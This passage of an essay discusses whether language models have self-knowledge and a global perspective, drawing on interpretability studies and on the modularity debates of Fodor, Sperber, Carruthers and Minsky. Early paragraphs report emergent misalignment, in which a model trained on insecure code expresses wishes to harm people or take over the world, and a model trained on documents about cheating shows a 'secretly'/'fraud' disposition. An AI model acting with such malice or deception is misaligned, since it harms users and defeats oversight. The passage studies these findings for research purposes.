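Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers. The models could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree, and did better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question. But they tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers. The experimenters note that the models could not distinguish text they had written from text someone else had supplied. Their apparent self-assessment was therefore an assessment of the text, regardless of who had written it.

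To test self-knowledge more directly, researchers added a small output to the model and trained it to predict, before the model answered a question, whether the answer would be correct. After training on trivia, it could partly identify which maths and coding questions the model would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

Such a predictor might only learn which questions are hard for everyone. A test of this possibility compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and found that each was better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This is perhaps the best evidence in these studies that a pretrained model contains information specifically about itself, but the effect was modest, and the model needed extra training to express this information.

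Post-training makes a model's judgment of an answer depend on whether the answer is its own or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models the same answer, presented either as the assistant's own or as the user's. The models were more confident in the answer when it was presented as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the measure of confidence. Having a standpoint made the assessment worse here, because the answer was the same in both cases.

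### When narrow training changes the whole character

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can reveal whether it has something that influences all its output. Marks and colleagues describe several such experiments. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond to simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. In a related experiment, a model trained to use outdated names for birds responded as if it were the 19th century and stated that the United States had 38 states.

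Marks and colleagues explain these results with the same reasoning as in the vitamin example. Someone who sabotages code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious character more probable. If the user asked for insecure code, writing it is merely helpful.

A commenter in the forum discussion objects that this account could equally well have predicted a harmless, incompetent character, since most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but badly trained. One reply is that the examples looked deliberate, which the commenter disputes. The bird names answer the objection better, because outdated names clearly point to an earlier century. Still, predictions made before the experiments would have been more convincing than explanations given afterwards.

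Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the network, so the broad change doesn't by itself show that a coding module shares information with the rest of the model. Better evidence comes from inside GPT-4o, where researchers found a feature that became more active after this kind of training. The misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Pretraining therefore seems to produce representations of character that can influence answers on many subjects.

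GPT-4o had already been post-trained, so it had a default character that the fine-tuning could change. In a base model, the same kind of representation would normally depend on the speaker, becoming active during a villain's speech and inactive when someone else speaks. The base model would therefore have a shared representation of a point of view without keeping that point of view throughout a text.

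Training on documents can apparently make such an attitude more permanent. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had been fine-tuned on invented documents about cheating in programming tasks but had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. When the model's reply to an ordinary coding request began with "I", the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which were essentially absent from a version trained without those documents. Training only to predict text can therefore give a model a lasting disposition if the documents consistently support it. Ordinary pretraining data contains many conflicting attitudes, so it pushes the model much less strongly toward any one of them.

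## Would modularity show that a model lacks a global perspective?

Even if researchers established that a pretrained model consists entirely of specialised modules, it would take a further argument to show that the model has no global perspective. That argument seems to run as follows:

1. The model consists of specialised parts. Each handles one kind of input and uses its own stored information.
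2. So no part can use what the other parts compute.
3. A global perspective requires information from many parts to come together.
4. So the model has no global perspective.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 without an unstated premise, that the parts have no common channel through which they could receive each other's results. If "isolated" parts are defined as parts that exchange nothing at all, step 2 is true by definition. But step 1 is then true only if the parts exchange nothing, and the discovery of specialised neurons or circuits can't establish that.

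### Two lunch planners and a predictor of columnists

Three imaginary systems show how much depends on the hidden premise. The first two help a family decide whether Anna and Ben can meet for lunch. Anna and Ben are each in either Bath or York on a given day, and they can meet if they are in the same city. Four specialist programs can each read one set of records: Anna's diary, Ben's diary, the train timetable and the weather forecast.

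In the first system, each specialist gives "yes" a score, and the system answers yes if the average is high enough. Suppose the timetable and the forecast don't change, so that their scores are fixed. Let a(Bath) be the score from Anna's specialist when she is in Bath, b(Bath) the score from Ben's specialist when he is there, and T the total that the two diary scores have to exceed. To be right in all four cases, the system needs:

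a(Bath) + b(Bath) > T

a(York) + b(York) > T

a(Bath) + b(York) ≤ T

a(York) + b(Bath) ≤ T

Adding the first two lines shows that the four scores must sum to more than 2T, but adding the last two shows that they can't. No choice of scores satisfies both conditions, so the system gets at least one case wrong however good its specialists are. The system contains all the information it needs, but the score from Anna's specialist can't depend on where Ben is.

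The second system has the same four specialists and a shared page that all of them can read and write. Anna's specialist writes that she is in York. Ben's specialist reads this, checks Ben's diary and writes that he is there too. The forecast specialist looks up York and suggests eating indoors. The specialists are as specialised as before. Ben's specialist never opens Anna's diary, and deleting the forecast specialist would leave the other three working. But the system now has shared access and, for this question, connected knowledge.

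The system could also have a point of view, at least in a modest sense. The family could put a lasting rule on the page, such as that Anna has to be back at work by two, and design the specialists to check every proposal, including their own, against it. Without such a rule, the system would still share and connect its information but would have no stable point of view.

The third system is a single network with no specialists. Whichever neuron or direction an experimenter removes, everything the network does gets worse to about the same degree. (Rotating the activity of a modular network wouldn't be enough to produce this, because the specialists would reappear as directions.) The network predicts what two newspaper columnists will write about roads. One welcomes every new road and opposes every closure, and the other does the reverse. If s is 1 for the first columnist and −1 for the second,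 and p is 1 for a new road and −1 for a closure, then:

score for "welcome" = s × p

To get this right, the network has to combine information about the author and the proposal. But for either proposal, the average score over the two columnists is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the network has no leaning for or against roads that is independent of the columnist.

The first two systems contain the same specialists, so specialisation can't determine whether a system has a global perspective. The third shows that a system can be thoroughly entangled and still lack one, so evidence of entanglement would not show that a language model has a global perspective.

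### Fodor on central thought

The strict notion of a module comes from Fodor, but his theory doesn't treat modules as a sign that a mind lacks a global perspective. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) contrasts a blink with a chess move. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you're sure the friend would never hurt you. A chess move depends on whether the player wants to win and on what they believe about the game and their opponent. Perception draws inferences, as thought does, but like the blink it ignores much of what the person knows.

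Higher thought, by contrast, integrates information "across superficially dissimilar domains". Fodor thinks it makes sense for a mind to have both fast, encapsulated perception, which detects a predator in time, and slower thought, which corrects and combines what perception delivers. On this theory, the same mind has isolated modules and a global perspective.

The other half of Fodor's theory gives the inference some support, because he argued that modules could not carry out central thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his 1983 argument, which starts from two properties of belief formation. Belief formation is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Botany could bear on astronomy, for example, if someone found the connection. It is also Quinean (after the philosopher W. V. Quine), meaning that the case for a belief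 depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity. An encapsulated system can't consult everything the person knows, so it can't form beliefs in either of these ways.

If that is right, a system made only of modules would lack the kind of connected knowledge that humans have. But Fodor didn't think central thought was well understood. He wrote in the 1983 book that convincing arguments for nonmodularity should be met with "considerable gloom", because modules might be the only mental systems that scientists can seriously hope to understand.

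The argument shows at most that no single encapsulated system could form beliefs in this way. Many such systems might still be able to do it together. For example, neither diary specialist alone can tell whether Anna and Ben are in the same city, but the two can work it out with a shared page.

### Can a mind made only of modules think flexibly?

Defenders of massive modularity hold that the human mind is modular throughout, including the parts that reason and plan. Fodor argued against this view in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Sperber's reply, *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001), says that an optimist would attribute thinking to the whole network of modules "and not any one box in particular".

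Sperber's example is a man who wakes up, sees a wet street and infers that it has rained. He should not infer this on the first of the month, when the council washes the street. Sperber proposes that the man can recognise this exception without any part of his mind surveying everything he knows, because his modules compete for limited resources. When the date and the wet street are both on his mind, the fact about street-washing becomes more salient, so the module that uses it is more likely to get the resources it needs. The system as a whole therefore responds to context, even though each module follows a fixed local rule.

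Sperber's proposal assumes that the right fact becomes salient at the right moment, which is a large part of what Fodor thought nobody could explain. Sperber admits that the proposal is vague and claims only that Fodor has not ruled it out. But even a vague possibility weakens the argument that a modular system must lack a global perspective, since that argument holds only if modules could never produce one.

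The philosopher Peter Carruthers made the fullest case for massive modularity in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), which sets out to explain how many semi-independent modules could produce flexible and creative thought. Carruthers, in *On Fodor’s Problem*, gives a shorter version, in which language connects the modules:

1. Modules for different subjects, such as people, animals or physical objects, each produce thoughts about their own subject.
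2. The language faculty turns these thoughts into sentences and combines sentences that refer to the same things.
3. The person hears the combined sentence in their head as inner speech.
4. The faculty that understands speech passes the sentence to all the modules, which draw further conclusions from it.

For example, one module might produce "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another "The toy is by the blue wall". Grammar allows "blue" to move into the first sentence, which gives "the long blue wall on the left" without any module having to process both shape and colour.

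Carruthers defines a module by the limits on its stored information, not on its inputs. A module could accept a sentence about anything and still consult only its own small database to process it. For example, Ben's specialist in the second lunch system can receive any message from the page, but it looks up the answer only in Ben's diary.

Carruthers also suggests how such a mind could check a claim against its beliefs without consulting all of them. Given "Buffaloes are dangerous", it searches for beliefs about buffaloes and beliefs about harmless things, and lets each module draw conclusions that may prompt further searches. This could miss a relevant belief that mentions neither, unless a module supplied the link. He can accept some misses. He thinks Fodor made the problem look harder by comparing thought with science, in which many people work with written records over months or even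 centuries. One person thinking for a few seconds can't be expected to find every connection between botany and astronomy.

The proposal is a sketch, and philosophers disagree about whether language can play this role. Massive modularity itself lacks strong support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the general arguments for it unconvincing and the evidence from brain injuries thin. Carruthers argues, for instance, that a processor with access to all of a person's beliefs would face an unmanageable number of combinations. The encyclopedia replies, following Richard Samuels, that a system can have access to all of those beliefs without consulting them all. But the inference about global perspective depends only on whether a modular system could have one, not on whether human minds are massively modular.

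### Fodor's objection in 2000

Commentators disagree about whether Fodor thought a massively modular mind could infer the best explanation, as a doctor does when choosing the illness that best accounts for all the symptoms. In *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, Clarke reads Fodor as arguing that it could not, because the best explanation depends on global properties such as simplicity and relevance. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker reads him as granting that it could, but rejecting such a system as implausible for other reasons. If Pinker is right, the best-known critic of massive modularity accepted that modules alone could support this kind of global reasoning.

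One objection in Fodor's 2000 book is that if every module handles one subject, something has to send each piece of information to the right module. That router must handle all subjects, so it can't be specialised itself. H. Clark Barrett replied in 2005 with an analogy to enzymes, which float among many molecules and act only on those that fit them. Modules could likewise put their outputs in a common pool, and each could respond to whatever matched its own pattern. This removes the need for a general-purpose router, but only by adding a common channel, which the hidden premise rules out.

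Some of the disagreement may be verbal. David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that defenders of massive modularity mean only that the mind has functionally specialised parts, while opponents mean that the parts are encapsulated. A philosopher has objected that most defenders mean something stronger than specialisation and that some opponents care more about subject matter than encapsulation. Still, the ambiguity between specialisation and encapsulation can make the argument about language models seem stronger than it is.

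### Minsky's simple agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, went further than Carruthers and proposed building a mind from parts too simple to think. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he calls these parts agents and says that intelligence appears only when they join "in certain very special ways". He suspects that much of a mind's power comes from the messy connections between them.

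Minsky's agents are therefore extremely specialised but closely connected. In his view, we shouldn't expect to find a global perspective in a single agent, and its absence there isn't evidence about whether the society has one. The same applies to a single attention head in a language model.

Very simple agents can't understand much of what other agents send them. In *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, Minsky (1977) examined how the agents' simplicity affects communication between parts of one mind, using an earlier version of the theory that he developed with Seymour Papert. Carruthers avoids much of this difficulty by giving his modules structured thoughts and a common language. Minsky's proposal depends heavily on the details of the special connections, so by itself it doesn't show that any particular collection of simple parts would be a mind.

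### Two common channels in a transformer

The hidden premise is false for a transformer, because every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, so the architecture itself provides a common channel. An ordinary MLP layer works somewhat like Barrett's pool. All its neurons receive the contents of the stream, and each activates to the extent that those contents match its weights, without a separate mechanism that routes them to particular neurons.

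Wide access doesn't cause the explosion of combinations that Carruthers feared, either. For each new token, an attention head compares its query with one key per position, so the number of comparisons grows with the length of the text rather than with the number of possible word combinations.

The text a model generates is a second shared channel. It lets a late layer's result reach earlier layers at the next token, which the residual stream alone doesn't allow. The nearest parallel in the philosophical literature is Carruthers's account of inner speech. In both cases, a system puts the combined work of its parts into words and then takes those words back in, so that all the parts can use them.

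This channel is much narrower than the residual stream. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, while the stream at one position consists of thousands of numbers. But 17 bits is enough for many purposes. For example, it takes only one bit to tell Ben's specialist which of two cities Anna is in.

A pretrained model is limited more by what it writes. In pretraining, the model reads text that already exists, so training rewards it for using earlier words but never for writing words that would help its own later predictions. It learns to write what the author would probably write next. If that author would state an answer without showing the working, the intermediate results never enter the text. Post-training can reward a model for written steps that lead to a right answer. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, some models failed to combine two separately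 learned facts but succeeded when they wrote out the steps. All of these models had been post-trained.

### What if the channel goes largely unused?

A defender of the original argument can accept all this and reply that a shared channel may carry little information. If the specialists in the second lunch system never learned to read each other's entries, the shared page would be useless. A residual stream would likewise be useless if few parts of the model read what the others write.

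This reply is sound, but it changes the argument. The same specialised parts could use the channel heavily or hardly at all, so the conclusion would depend on measuring how much information passes between them and what effect it has, rather than on finding specialised parts.

The reply could undermine the claim that a model's parts share access to information. If hardly any part used what other parts wrote to the residual stream, information would not be widely available within the model, even if the architecture allowed it to be. The J-space experiments are evidence against this isolation in the models tested, including at least one base model, though the evidence is clearer for some kinds of information than for others.

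Modularity could also affect how well a model connects what it knows, though less directly. A model can't combine two facts within a single pass if the part that retrieves one never receives the other. But the model can also fail to combine them for other reasons, such as retrieving one too late in the pass, so these failures are poor evidence that its parts don't share information.

The reply doesn't apply to whether a model has a point of view. The columnist network uses all its information together and still has no stable opinion. Conversely, four specialists that never communicate could all give cautious scores, and their average would then be cautious about every proposal. Such a system would at least assess situations consistently, and it could also assess its own answers if it received them as new input, as a language model does with the text it has just written. Whether a pretrained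 model has a stable point of view therefore depends much more on whether its training rewards the same standards in every context than on how much its parts communicate.
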